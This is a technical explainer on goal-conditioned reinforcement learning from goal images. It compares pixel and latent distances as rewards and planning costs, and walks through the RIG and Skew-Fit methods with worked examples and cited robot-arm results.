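# Image goals and latent distances in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

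## Goal images, encoders and distances

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot, by trial and error. The agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also takes a goal as an input, so one trained agent can carry out many tasks. The goal can be a set of coordinates or a picture of the finished task, called a goal image. With goal images, a person can set a new task by arranging the scene as it should look at the end, photographing it and putting everything back.

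In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, to push a puck across a table to the position shown in a photograph. Camera images were the only input from the scene.

A state *s* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm and the puck. An action *a* is the next command, here a velocity for the tip of the arm. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from *s* onwards under the policy. In the goal-conditioned version, as set out in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam,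 Doan and colleagues, 2019), the policy, the reward and the value function also take the goal *g* as an input: π(a | s, g), r(s, a, g) and V(s, g). If the reward is −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal, and γ is 1, then V(s, g) is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

The robot cannot observe the state *s* directly. Nair and colleagues treat the camera image as if it were the state, which is a simplification because a still image does not show how fast the puck is sliding.

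Without a goal image, someone has to write the reward by hand. For the puck, that might be minus the distance between the puck and its target, plus a term that rewards moving the arm to the puck. To compute this reward, the robot needs the puck's coordinates, which requires a detector or tracker. A door or a ball needs a different formula and perhaps a different detector. With a goal image, every task can use the same rule, which gives a higher reward the closer the current view is to the image. But this rule needs a definition of "closer", and as Venkattaramanujam and colleagues point out, choosing a distance can take as much human knowledge of the task as writing a reward.

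### Why not compare the pixels

The obvious distance subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. This is the mean squared error, or MSE.

The sum of squared pixel differences can be larger for a finished task than for an unfinished one. Suppose a grey-scale image, 64 pixels on a side, shows a dark puck on a striped table. The table's vertical stripes are one pixel wide and alternate between brightness 100 and 120, and the puck is a square of 4 by 4 pixels with brightness 20. If the puck is exactly where the goal image shows it but the camera has shifted the view one pixel sideways, light stripes fall on dark ones almost everywhere. Some 4,076 table pixels each differ by 20, and their squared differences alone add up to about 1.63 million. If the camera hasn't moved but the puck is in the opposite corner, only 32 pixels change, 16 where the puck should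 be and 16 where it is. The sum is then 262,400, about a sixth of the sum for the finished task.

The sum stays at 262,400 wherever the puck lies, as long as it does not overlap its target, so the arm could push the puck most of the way across the table without changing the sum. If the arm were as bright as the puck, covered 400 pixels and was entirely out of place, it would add 25 times as much as the puck does.

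These numbers are invented, but researchers have observed each of the effects. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein. Noise, blur and JPEG compression gave MSEs of 308 to 313, while a small sideways shift, with negligible loss of visible quality, gave 871 in one direction and 873 in the other. People hardly notice such shifts. In the study in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), they judged two images one pixel apart to be the same in 80.7% of responses. Wang and Bovik attribute the problem to assumptions in the formula. MSE ignores how pixels are arranged, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves it unchanged, and it gives every pixel equal weight.

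*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the pixel distance as a simulated point moves to a goal in a room with a wall. The distance stays at the same noisy level until the point is close to the goal, so it doesn't show progress before then. The point arrives after four seconds, but the distance never drops to zero because no two views match exactly.

Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018) warned in *Robustness via Retrying* that any cost computed over the whole image favours large objects, so a planner lines up the robot's arm and ignores small objects on the table. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Know Thyself*, using the simulator itself to predict the results of actions, which ruled out prediction errors as a cause of failure. A simulated robot had to push one of three objects 10 cm, to within 1 cm of its place in the goal image. It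 succeeded in 16% of trials with a pixel cost and in 95% with a cost that left out the robot's own pixels. The goal images contained no robot, and under the pixel cost the planner tended to move the arm out of the picture instead of moving the object.

That test is hard on a pixel cost because the arm's presence alone counts as an error. In another simulated pushing test by Hu and colleagues, which used the robot that had supplied the training data, a system with a pixel cost completed 86 of 100 pushes, and the robot-aware system completed 92.

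### From images to latents

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, called the image's latent. Nair and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Ideally, a slight camera movement would barely change the latent, while a displaced puck would change it a lot, so distances between latents would reflect changes in the scene better than distances between images do.

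Distance in an encoder's latent space is not guaranteed to work better than pixel distance. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), simulated agents had to bring a string of pearls into a given shape. Agents trained on pixel distance ended at a median distance of 0.54 from the target shape, and those trained on distance in an autoencoder's latent space ended at 0.59, with overlapping error ranges. The images were clean and the background never changed, which is about the best case for pixel distance. The same paper found pixel distance a poor measure on real images with novel objects.

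Two formulas for the distance recur. Write *z* for the latent of the current view and *z_g* for the latent of the goal image. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between them:

‖z − z_g‖ = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)² )

The cosine distance compares only their directions:

1 − (z · z_g) / (‖z‖ ‖z_g‖)

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The two formulas can disagree about which of two states is nearer the goal. Let the goal latent be (4, 3), and take two states A and B:

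| State | Latent | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (8, 6) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 1.41 | 0.04 |

Euclidean distance puts B nearer the goal, but cosine distance puts A nearer. A's cosine distance is zero because it lies in exactly the goal's direction, only twice as far out. Ignoring that difference in length does harm if length carries information about the task, such as how far along the table the puck is. If the encoder scales every latent to length 1, the two distances rank latents the same way, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance.

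Many planners use the squared Euclidean distance or the MSE between latents. Both rank states by closeness to the goal in the same order as the Euclidean distance, but squaring changes the sum of rewards over several steps.

### A reward or a planner's cost

One use of the distance is to supply the reward during training. After each step the agent receives −‖z − z_g‖, and over many episodes the policy learns to choose actions that make the sum of these rewards large. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues instead use a threshold. Their reward is 0 until the distance falls below a set value, then 1, and the episode ends. After training, the policy acts without computing the distance.

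A planner needs a world model, a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. The planner runs many candidate action sequences through the model and scores each by the distance between its predicted final latent and the goal latent, called the terminal cost. The search commonly uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new candidates around the best ones. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence and takes a new picture, and the planner searches again.

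The same encoder can be used for both planning and rewards. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) trained an encoder inside a planning network that could steer towards a goal image by itself, though not always quickly. It then kept only the encoder and used distances in its latent space as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What it means to track progress

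A distance is useful in either place if it tracks progress on the task. That phrase covers three separate demands:

1. The distance is smallest only when the task is done.
2. It ranks states by how much remains to be done.
3. It falls along a route that the agent can actually take.

Suppose an agent is against a wall, with the goal just on the other side and a doorway some way along. Suppose also that the encoder recovers positions perfectly, so the latent distance is the straight-line distance from agent to goal. This distance is zero only at the goal, so no unfinished state can be mistaken for a finished one. But to reach the doorway, the agent must first move away from the goal, which increases the distance. Its starting position is therefore a false minimum, many steps from the goal but with a lower latent distance than any position the agent can move to next.

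Suppose the distance is 2 at the wall and 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 at successive steps of the detour. A planner that looks three steps ahead keeps the agent at the wall, because the detour would end at a distance of 5 and standing still would end at 2. The planner has to look at least seven steps ahead for the detour to end lower than standing still, but a longer horizon means more sequences to search and prediction errors that build up from step to step.

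The same numbers cause less trouble when used as a reward. Over a 20-step episode with no discounting, the agent loses 40 by standing still and 22 by taking the detour, so training can favour the detour, provided the agent happens to go through the doorway during practice. With a discount factor of 0.8, the losses are about 9.9 and 13.6, so standing still is again the better choice.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested this case in DotWall, a simulated environment where a ball moves in two rooms joined by a doorway. They used an encoder pretrained on other images. With the plain latent distance as its cost, the planner reached the goal in 21 of 25 trials when the ball and goal were in the same room, but in only 4 of 23 when the wall blocked the straight path. They then fitted a small correction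 to the distance, without changing the encoder, world model or search settings, and the planner succeeded in 22 of the 23 blocked trials. The world model's predictions had therefore been good enough, and the earlier failures came from the distance.

A pixel cost can mislead a robot even when no wall is in the way. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) notes that when a robot must carry an object from one place to another, a pixel cost tends to send the gripper straight to the destination, when it should first fetch the object.

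The ranking requirement depends on what "remains to be done" means. If it means the number of steps on the shortest possible route, a distance that ranked every state correctly would also decrease along that route, and separately requiring a usable route would add nothing. But real distances get only part of the ranking right, and the errors may occur at states the agent has to pass through.

Rank correlation measures how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. Spearman's version replaces each measurement with its rank, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

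You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, applied it to TwoRoom, another simulation with two rooms and a doorway. For one goal, they compared the squared Euclidean latent distance from every open position with the length of the shortest walkable path. The rank correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal along that path, but −0.17 over all positions. The latent distance was zero at the goal but also dipped in places far away. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one region.

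In the same environment, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the latent distance with a learned value function, which estimates the remaining cost along a route. Most of the planners then succeeded nearly every time at a 25-step horizon, although their search methods differed greatly.

The planning cost that best predicts spatial distance to the goal may not produce the most successful plans. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three planning costs by how well they predict this distance and by how often planning with them succeeds. Their agreement scores were 0.437, 0.9897 and 0.819, and their success rates were 26%, 88% and 98%, respectively. The paper's explanation for why the third cost outperformed the second is that success tracked reachability, which spatial distance leaves out.

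## RIG: distance in an autoencoder's latent space as the reward

Nair and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning with imagined goals, or RIG. Its reward is minus the Euclidean distance between the latents of the current view and the goal. During training, the robot practises on goals it draws at random from the latent space, so nobody has to photograph training goals. A person supplies a goal image only after training, to specify a task.

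The policy's input, the practice goals and the reward all come from the same encoder. If its latents don't represent the puck, the policy gets no information about the puck, no practice goal involves it, and moving it doesn't affect the reward.

### Training the encoder

The robot begins by moving at random and recording images. In simulation, 100 images were enough for a task in which the arm only had to reach a position, and the other tasks used 10,000. RIG then trains a β-VAE on these images.

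For each image *s*, the encoder of a β-VAE produces a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ in every dimension *i* of the latent space. Together they describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, q(z | s). Training draws a latent *z* from this distribution, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from *z*. Both networks adjust to maximise

L = E[ log p(s | z) ] − β · D_KL( q(z | s) ‖ p(z) )

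The first term, averaged over draws of *z*, is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the image's actual pixels. The second term is a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. In one dimension, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, but an encoder that gives every image those values passes on no information. For an image placed at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 3.8, so the penalty is about 3.8β.

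Nair and colleagues set β to 5 and found values between about 1 and 10 effective. These numbers don't carry over to other implementations, because the right β depends on details such as whether the code sums or averages the reconstruction error over the pixels. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) used a penalty weight of 0.001 when it re-implemented RIG as a baseline.

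The penalty is also the reason to expect distances in this latent space to reflect how similar images look. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, explain that the penalty pushes the distributions of different images together until they overlap. The decoder then sometimes receives a latent that could have come from either of two images. Rebuilding the wrong one adds little reconstruction error if the two look alike, so training tends to place similar images next to each other.

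They illustrated this with pictures of a blurred dot in different positions. With β at 150, two latent dimensions held the dot's horizontal and vertical position, and a small step in the latent space moved the dot slightly. With β at 1, the position was spread over four dimensions, and in some places a small step made the dot jump. Such jumps make latent distance an unreliable reward, because two latents can be close together while their dots are far apart.

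"Look alike" still means alike pixel by pixel, because that is how the decoder's errors are measured. Training the encoder therefore brings back some of the weakness of pixel distance. Encoding a feature that changes few pixels reduces reconstruction error only slightly, so the encoder may leave it out. Small objects are particularly at risk of being left out. Burgess and colleagues slowly increased the amount of information a simplified model could use to describe a white shape on a black background. The model encoded the shape's position first, then its size, then which shape it was, and finally its rotation.

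### Practising on imagined goals

The latents of the recorded images do not spread out exactly as the prior does, so RIG fits a new Gaussian to them, with its own mean and variance in each dimension. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a latent *z_g* from the fitted Gaussian. This is the imagined goal. The decoder could turn it into a picture, but RIG's training never needs one.
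2. Run the policy towards *z_g* with some random noise in its actions. Store every step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, as the view before, the action, the view after and the goal.
3. Draw stored steps from the buffer, replace the goal in some of them, and compute the reward r = −‖z′ − z_g‖, where *z′* is the latent after the action.
4. Use these steps to update the value function and the policy.

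RIG also periodically trains the β-VAE further on a mixture of the original images and new ones. As the policy improves, it reaches states that random movement never produced, and without this further training the encoder's output for those states would be arbitrary.

Replacing the goal in step 3 is called goal relabelling. It works because the effect of an action on the arm and the puck doesn't depend on which goal the robot was pursuing. Suppose one step moved the latent from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the goal was (3, 0), for a reward of −2. The same step would have earned −1 if the goal had been (1, 1), and −3 if it had been (−2, 0). RIG can train the value function on all three versions of the step.

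RIG draws half of the training goals from the fitted Gaussian. The other half are states that the robot reached later in the same episode, so they are known to be reachable. This strategy comes from an earlier method, hindsight experience replay (HER). Goals from the Gaussian are more varied, but some may be unreachable. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) calls this a key limitation, because the sampling assumes that every state in the dataset is reachable at any time, which can fail when the scene changes. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) builds on RIG and identifies the same problem.

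The value function here is Q(z, a, z_g), the expected return after taking action *a* with latent *z* and goal *z_g*. For each stored step, training reduces

½ [ Q(z, a, z_g) − ( r + γ max_a′ Q(z′, a′, z_g) ) ]²

The part in round brackets is the reward from the step plus the discounted value of the best next action. Repeated updates carry information about rewards near the goal back to earlier states. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q. With RIG's discount factor of 0.99, the agent at the wall in the earlier example would lose about 36.4 over 20 steps by standing still but only 21.5 by taking the detour.

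### The distance as a probability

Nair and colleagues gave a probabilistic argument for using latent distance as a reward. It starts from a weighted distance, the Mahalanobis distance:

‖z − z_g‖_A = √( (z − z_g)ᵀ A (z − z_g) )

The matrix *A* holds the weights. Let *A* be the encoder's precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix. Because the encoder gives each dimension its own independent variance, this matrix has 1/σᵢ² along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

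‖z − z_g‖_A² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Each difference now counts in standard deviations. Compare this with the log probability density of the goal latent under the encoder's distribution for the current view, where *d* is the number of dimensions:

log q(z_g | s) = −½ Σᵢ (z_g,ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² − Σᵢ log σᵢ − (d/2) log 2π

RIG uses the mean as the latent of the current view, so zᵢ = μᵢ and the first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the variances stay the same, a smaller distance means the goal latent is more probable, so the reward favours states whose images the encoder could plausibly have mapped to *z_g*. An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to a single point rather than a distribution, so its distances can't be interpreted this way.

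The condition about variances matters because the encoder computes σᵢ from the image, so the term Σᵢ log σᵢ can differ between states. Two states at the same Mahalanobis distance from the goal can therefore give it different probabilities. The paper writes the relation as a proportionality and leaves this term out.

Nair and colleagues compared the two distances on simulated pushing, changing only the reward, and plain Euclidean distance did significantly better than the weighted distance. They suspected that small variances in the encoder were producing enormous rewards. In the weighted distance, a difference of 0.5 counts as 1 when σ is 0.5, but as 50 when σ is 0.01. This fits the account by Burgess and colleagues, in which shrinking a variance is one way an encoder stores more information, so the best-encoded features could be the ones whose differences are inflated most. Nobody tested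 the suspicion directly, for example by setting a lower limit on the variances.

Nair and colleagues argue that Euclidean distance has the same effect, since minimizing it also brings *z* close to *z_g*. Both distances are zero at the same latent, but they can rank other states differently. For example, suppose two states have the same standard deviations, σ = 0.1 in the first latent dimension and σ = 1 in the second. State A is off by 0.3 in the first dimension, and state B is off by 1 in the second. A is nearer to the goal in Euclidean distance (0.3 against 1), but B is nearer in Mahalanobis distance (1 against 3). The probabilistic argument therefore supports the location of the Euclidean distance's minimum but not its ranking of states short of the goal, so the case for that ranking has to come from experiments.

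### Results in simulation

The 2018 experiments used a simulated Sawyer arm in five tasks: reaching a position, pushing one puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door, and picking up and placing a small ball. For each test, the simulator arranged the scene in its goal configuration and took a picture to use as the goal image. The score was the true distance of the arm and the objects from their goal positions. RIG never had access to those positions in training.

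No earlier method could pursue arbitrary goal images without a reward based on the true state, so Nair and colleagues had to modify existing methods to use as baselines. One baseline applied HER directly to images and measured distance by mean squared pixel error. Another used distances in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder. Both practised on real images from the same distribution as the test goals, which gave them an advantage over RIG. The comparison also included an "oracle", an agent whose input and reward both used the true positions.

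RIG consistently beat every method except the oracle, which it nearly matched. On the hardest tasks, only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. With two pucks, RIG did better than the oracle, so the oracle is an imperfect standard for comparison. According to the paper, the oracle probably did worse because its reward had local minima.

It is harder to say how much of RIG's lead came from the latent distance, because the HER baseline not only used pixel error as its measure but also had to learn its policy from raw images, while RIG's policy received a compact latent. A separate experiment changed only RIG's reward. On pushing, the latent distance led to faster learning than pixel error, and over three simulated tasks it did as well or better. Even this comparison somewhat favored the latent distance. An imagined goal has no photograph, so the pixel reward compared the camera view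 with the decoder's reconstruction of the goal, which never matches a real view exactly.

Relabelling also contributed to RIG's performance. On pushing, replacement goals from either source worked much better than no relabelling, and drawing half from each worked best by a large margin. Nair and colleagues also tried this mixture on three tasks with a different simulated robot, where the agent knew the true state and needed no encoder. When the reward was a graded distance, HER's own relabelling often failed, but the mixture worked reasonably well. Some of RIG's advantage over the pixel baseline could therefore come from better relabelling rather than from the latent distance.

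An image stays the same size however many objects are in the scene, and another experiment tested this practical advantage. Nair and colleagues trained a policy with two pucks always present, then tested it with none, one or two. It did as well as in tests where both pucks were always present.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Nair and colleagues found the range of experiments very limited and questioned reproducibility because the baselines had been modified. The original implementation is public in an early version of the code library RLkit, which partly addresses the concern about reproducibility.

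### Results on the real robot

On the physical Sawyer, the reaching task took about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of interaction. RIG almost matched the state-based oracle on this task and did far better than the pixel-based baseline.

Learning to push the puck took about 25,000 samples. Nair and colleagues then ran 15 tests of each method and measured by hand how far the puck ended up from its goal position. The mean distance was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm for the pixel-based HER baseline (standard deviation 5.4 cm). The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 cm, so the 10.4 cm gap is very unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test goals. Tests of one trained policy cannot show how much the results would vary if the robot repeated the whole training.

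These measurements are the paper's best evidence that the latent distance was useful outside simulation. They cover only the puck, whereas the simulated score also counted the arm, and they did not depend on the encoder. But the two systems being compared differed in their inputs, rewards and relabelling, and the measurements record only where the puck stopped.

The learning curve for the same task is much weaker evidence. The robot had no access to the puck's true position during training, so Nair and colleagues plotted the return computed from the latent distance. The curve rises steadily, but it would also rise if the encoder registered only the arm and the policy got better at putting the arm in place. Without the manual measurements, nobody could tell the two cases apart.

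### Whether a smaller distance meant progress

Another reviewer of Nair and colleagues' paper asked for a figure showing how the latent reward correlates with the reward computed from true positions, but the published paper doesn't include one.

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) later tested the β-VAE distance in harder versions of RIG's simulated tasks, with extra objects and, in some versions, changing light or colours. It used policies trained with *Skew-Fit* (2019), a successor to RIG that keeps the reward but trains more often on rarer goals, and compared the latent distance with the true distance between the object and its goal at every step of a run. The β-VAE distance tracked the true distance less closely than the distance from an encoder trained with human labels did, especially when there was more than one object. The labels were answers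 to simple questions about pairs of images, such as which shows the door opened wider.

The same study measured how well single latent dimensions recorded the positions of the arm and of the object to be pushed. For the β-VAE, it took whichever dimension had the highest correlation with the true coordinate:

| Coordinate | β-VAE, one object | β-VAE, three objects | Encoder trained with labels, three objects |
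| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, x | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Arm, y | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Object, x | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Object, y | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

With one object, the β-VAE encoded the object less well than the arm, though results for the object varied a lot between training runs. With three objects, no single latent dimension was closely related to the position of the relevant object.

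I would not read the table as proof that RIG's encoder missed the puck.

This study trained its β-VAE on only 256 or 512 images before reinforcement learning began, whereas RIG used 10,000 for its pushing tasks. A position can also be spread over several dimensions, as in the blurred-dot example, and Euclidean distance would still reflect it. The step-by-step comparison of distances avoids this second problem and supports the same conclusion.

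A latent distance that is wrong in only a few places can still harm learning. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, point out that a pretrained encoder may be wrong in some parts of the observation space, and that the agent can exploit those errors to get more reward. They tested two kinds of reward error on a simulated reaching task with a yes-or-no reward. The agent still learned the task when they randomly withheld rewards it had earned, even at a very high error rate, but its performance fell sharply when they randomly gave it rewards it had not earned.

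RIG's reward is graded, so the result does not transfer exactly. The nearest equivalent of an unearned reward is a high reward for an unfinished state whose latent happens to be close to the goal's. Continuing to train the β-VAE reduces this risk in states the policy has started to visit. In one simulated experiment, Nair and colleagues dropped the initial image collection and trained the β-VAE on the policy's own images after every 3,000 steps. The resulting policy performed well, and much better than one with an untrained encoder, although the pushing task in this experiment was slightly easier than the main one.

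All of RIG's tests also used conditions that favour a β-VAE. The camera and background stayed fixed, and there were at most two pucks. In the two-puck task, each puck had its start and goal in its own half of the table, so neither had to travel around the other. On an open table, the straight line to the goal is usually close to a route the puck can take. The 2018 results therefore show that the distance can guide learning in a fixed, simple scene, but not how it behaves with obstacles, a moved camera or a changed background.

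Replacing a poor β-VAE distance may not be enough. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* also trained a version of Skew-Fit that sampled its practice goals from the β-VAE's latent space but computed its reward from distances in the latent space of the encoder trained with labels. The better distance helped only slightly, and only in the harder tasks. The large gains came from also sampling the practice goals from that encoder's latent space.

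## Skew-Fit: practising rarer goals with the same reward

A poor choice of practice goals can limit what an agent learns, even when its latent distance is sound. RIG's imagined goals resemble the images it has already recorded, so if nearly all of those images show a closed door, nearly all of the goals will too. The robot then practises leaving the door closed and records more images of it closed.

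Pong, Dalal and colleagues tried to break this loop in *Skew-Fit*, released in 2019 and published in revised form in 2020. They decoded the goals that RIG produced in three simulated tasks. In the decoded images, the door was always closed, the object to be lifted was in the same place, and the puck was often where it had started. Sampling goals evenly from all possible states would avoid the problem, but nobody knows in advance which images a robot's camera could produce, and almost any random array of pixels is noise. Skew-Fit starts from images the robot has collected and makes the rare ones more likely to become goals.

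### Varied goals that the agent can reach

The objective uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a set of possible goals it is H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), in bits. It is 0 if the agent always picks the same goal and 2 if it picks equally often among four. Pong and colleagues maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

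Raising H(G) means setting more varied goals. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the goal once the reached state is known, so lowering it means reaching the goals more reliably.

Suppose a door has four possible positions. A robot that always aims for "closed" and always succeeds scores 0 − 0 = 0 bits. A robot that aims for all four positions equally often but never moves the door scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A robot that aims for all four equally often and always succeeds scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

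The same quantity equals H(S) − H(S | G), so maximising it also encourages the robot to visit varied states. Maximising H(S) alone would produce a robot that visits many states but cannot reach a given goal.

### Reweighting what the agent has seen

Let p(s) be the share of visited states that are *s*, and p_φ(s) the density that the β-VAE assigns to *s*. Skew-Fit builds a new distribution,

p_skewed(s) ∝ p(s) · p_φ(s)^α, with −1 ≤ α < 0

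and uses it to choose goals and to train the next version of the β-VAE. Because α is negative, a low density gives a high weight.

Take three states that make up 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the robot's experience, and assume that the β-VAE's densities are exact. With α = −1, the weights are 1/0.7, 1/0.2 and 1/0.1, or about 1.43, 5 and 10. Multiplying each by its share gives 1, 1 and 1, so each state ends up with a third. With α = −0.5, the weights are 1.20, 2.24 and 3.16, and the products are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing by their sum, 1.600, gives the new shares:

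| | State A | State B | State C | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visited | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| α = −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| α = −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |

An α of −1 would even out the shares in one round if the densities were exact. But they are estimates, and a state with an estimated density near zero gets an enormous weight, so a few images can dominate training. Values nearer 0 are slower but steadier. Skew-Fit uses the weights as probabilities for drawing images from memory. Multiplying each image's training loss by its weight instead made the β-VAE's updates highly variable when the reweighting was strong.

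The gentler setting, α = −0.5, can also bring the states close to equal shares over several rounds. If the densities are exact and the robot reaches every goal it sets, the next round's experience has the reweighted shares. After *t* rounds, each state's share is proportional to its original share raised to the power (1 + α)^t, which is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. As the power approaches 0, the shares approach equality, and state A's share falls from 0.70 to 0.52, then 0.43, then 0.38.

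Pong and colleagues prove convergence to the uniform distribution under assumptions that a real robot meets only roughly: the set of valid states is bounded, the robot has some chance of visiting every one of them, it reaches its goals almost perfectly, and the data are unlimited. The density model can be inexact. If its log densities correlate positively with the true ones over the visited states, a round of reweighting raises the entropy when α is close enough to 0, though the proof gives no threshold.

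The assumption about visiting every state matters because reweighting cannot supply a goal the robot has never come near. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* and use a world model to seek out unfamiliar states.

Estimating the density of an image takes both halves of the β-VAE. Skew-Fit draws ten latents from the encoder's distribution for the image and averages

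p(z) · p(s | z) / q(z | s)

with terms from the prior, the decoder and the encoder, in that order. An image that the decoder rebuilds badly gets a low density, and so a high weight, whether or not the robot has seen many like it. These estimates are poor early on, so in the simulated arm tasks Skew-Fit trains the β-VAE without reweighting for the first 5,000 steps.

### The reward stays the same

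RIG's probabilistic argument for its reward had a gap, because the encoder could give each image a different variance. Skew-Fit's encoder learns only the mean and uses one fixed variance σ² for every image, which Pong and colleagues chose to keep the density estimates from collapsing to zero. The log probability of a goal latent is then

log q(z_g | s) = −‖z − z_g‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Maximising the log probability is therefore the same as minimising the squared Euclidean distance. Doing so also serves the objective, because a higher average log probability lowers an upper bound on H(G | S).

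Skew-Fit's algorithm uses the same reward as RIG, −‖z′ − z_g‖, without the square. Any improvement over RIG must therefore come from the goals, the encoder's weights or other details of training.

### Results on the robot arm

The simulated tests used RIG's pushing, door and pickup tasks, with goals spread evenly over the valid states. *Skew-Fit* plots the results as curves, and Mendonca and colleagues list the final distances between the object and its target:

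| Method | Pushing | Pickup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RIG | 7.7 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Skew-Fit | 4.9 cm | 1.8 cm |

The puck's targets covered an area of 30 by 20 cm, so a puck left at the centre would on average be about 9.7 cm from a random target. RIG's 7.7 cm is a modest improvement on leaving it there. Skew-Fit's 4.9 cm is clearly better but still far from precise. Six other additions to RIG, which chose goals differently or rewarded novelty, had final distances of 5.9 to 8.8 cm in pushing and 3.2 to 4.0 cm in pickup.

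RIG was at a disadvantage here compared with its original simulated experiments, which, according to Pong and colleagues, pretrained the β-VAE on images sampled evenly from each environment's states. Here, the encoder had to learn from whatever images the robot collected. Setting α to 0 gives a fairer comparison because it turns off the reweighting within the same system. Compared with that version, Skew-Fit halved the final distance in pushing.

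With Skew-Fit, the robot's rate of picking up the object rose substantially during training, while with the other methods it hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. Skew-Fit's gain came from this extra practice. A few accidental pickups produced rare images, those images became goals, and the robot then practised lifting the object. Unlike the learning curve from RIG's real robot, the pickup rate isn't computed from the latent distance.

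A physical Sawyer arm had to use a hook to pull a door open to the angle shown in a goal image. Nobody reset the arm or the door between attempts. Pong and colleagues tested each agent on five goals after every seven and a half minutes of practice and judged success by eye. RIG began to open the door only after five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, and the paper reports a 95% success rate. Pong and colleagues trained only one agent with each method, so the timings could change considerably in a repeat. RIG had only just begun to open the door, so the test shows that it learned more slowly than Skew-Fit, not that it was unable to learn the task.

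### When the distance is not at fault

Skew-Fit learned to open the door with the same latent-distance formula as RIG, so the formula alone cannot explain why RIG left the door closed for five hours. If the robot rarely practises opening the door, it has few chances to learn how, even with a perfect distance.

A simulated four-legged robot in a labyrinth gives cleaner evidence. Its reward was minus the straight-line distance between its true position and the goal, with no encoder involved. Skew-Fit was the only method to make significant progress. Most of the others set goals close to the start, so they failed to explore despite having exact coordinates. (This experiment used α = −2.5, outside the range that the theory covers. With exact densities, that value would make the rarest states the most common goals.)

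In the image tasks, the effect of Skew-Fit's goals is harder to separate from that of its encoder, because Skew-Fit also trains its β-VAE on the reweighted images. Pong and colleagues tested the effect on the β-VAE alone, using door images from a random policy, most of which showed the door closed. They measured negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on images with the door angles evenly represented. Ordinary training gave 20,178.0 and reweighted training gave 20,175.9, compared with 20,175.4 for a β-VAE trained on evenly spread images. Reweighting closed about four fifths of the gap. A β-VAE that models open doors better may also measure distances to them better, but this test did not measure distances.

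So a robot may ignore an object because its reward doesn't depend on the object, or because it never practises moving it. Using the true distance as the reward, while keeping the practice goals the same, helps distinguish these causes. If the robot still fails, a better latent distance is unlikely to be enough. The earlier experiment with label-trained encoders is consistent with this, since replacing the distance helped little until the practice goals changed as well.

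### Changing the encoder's data

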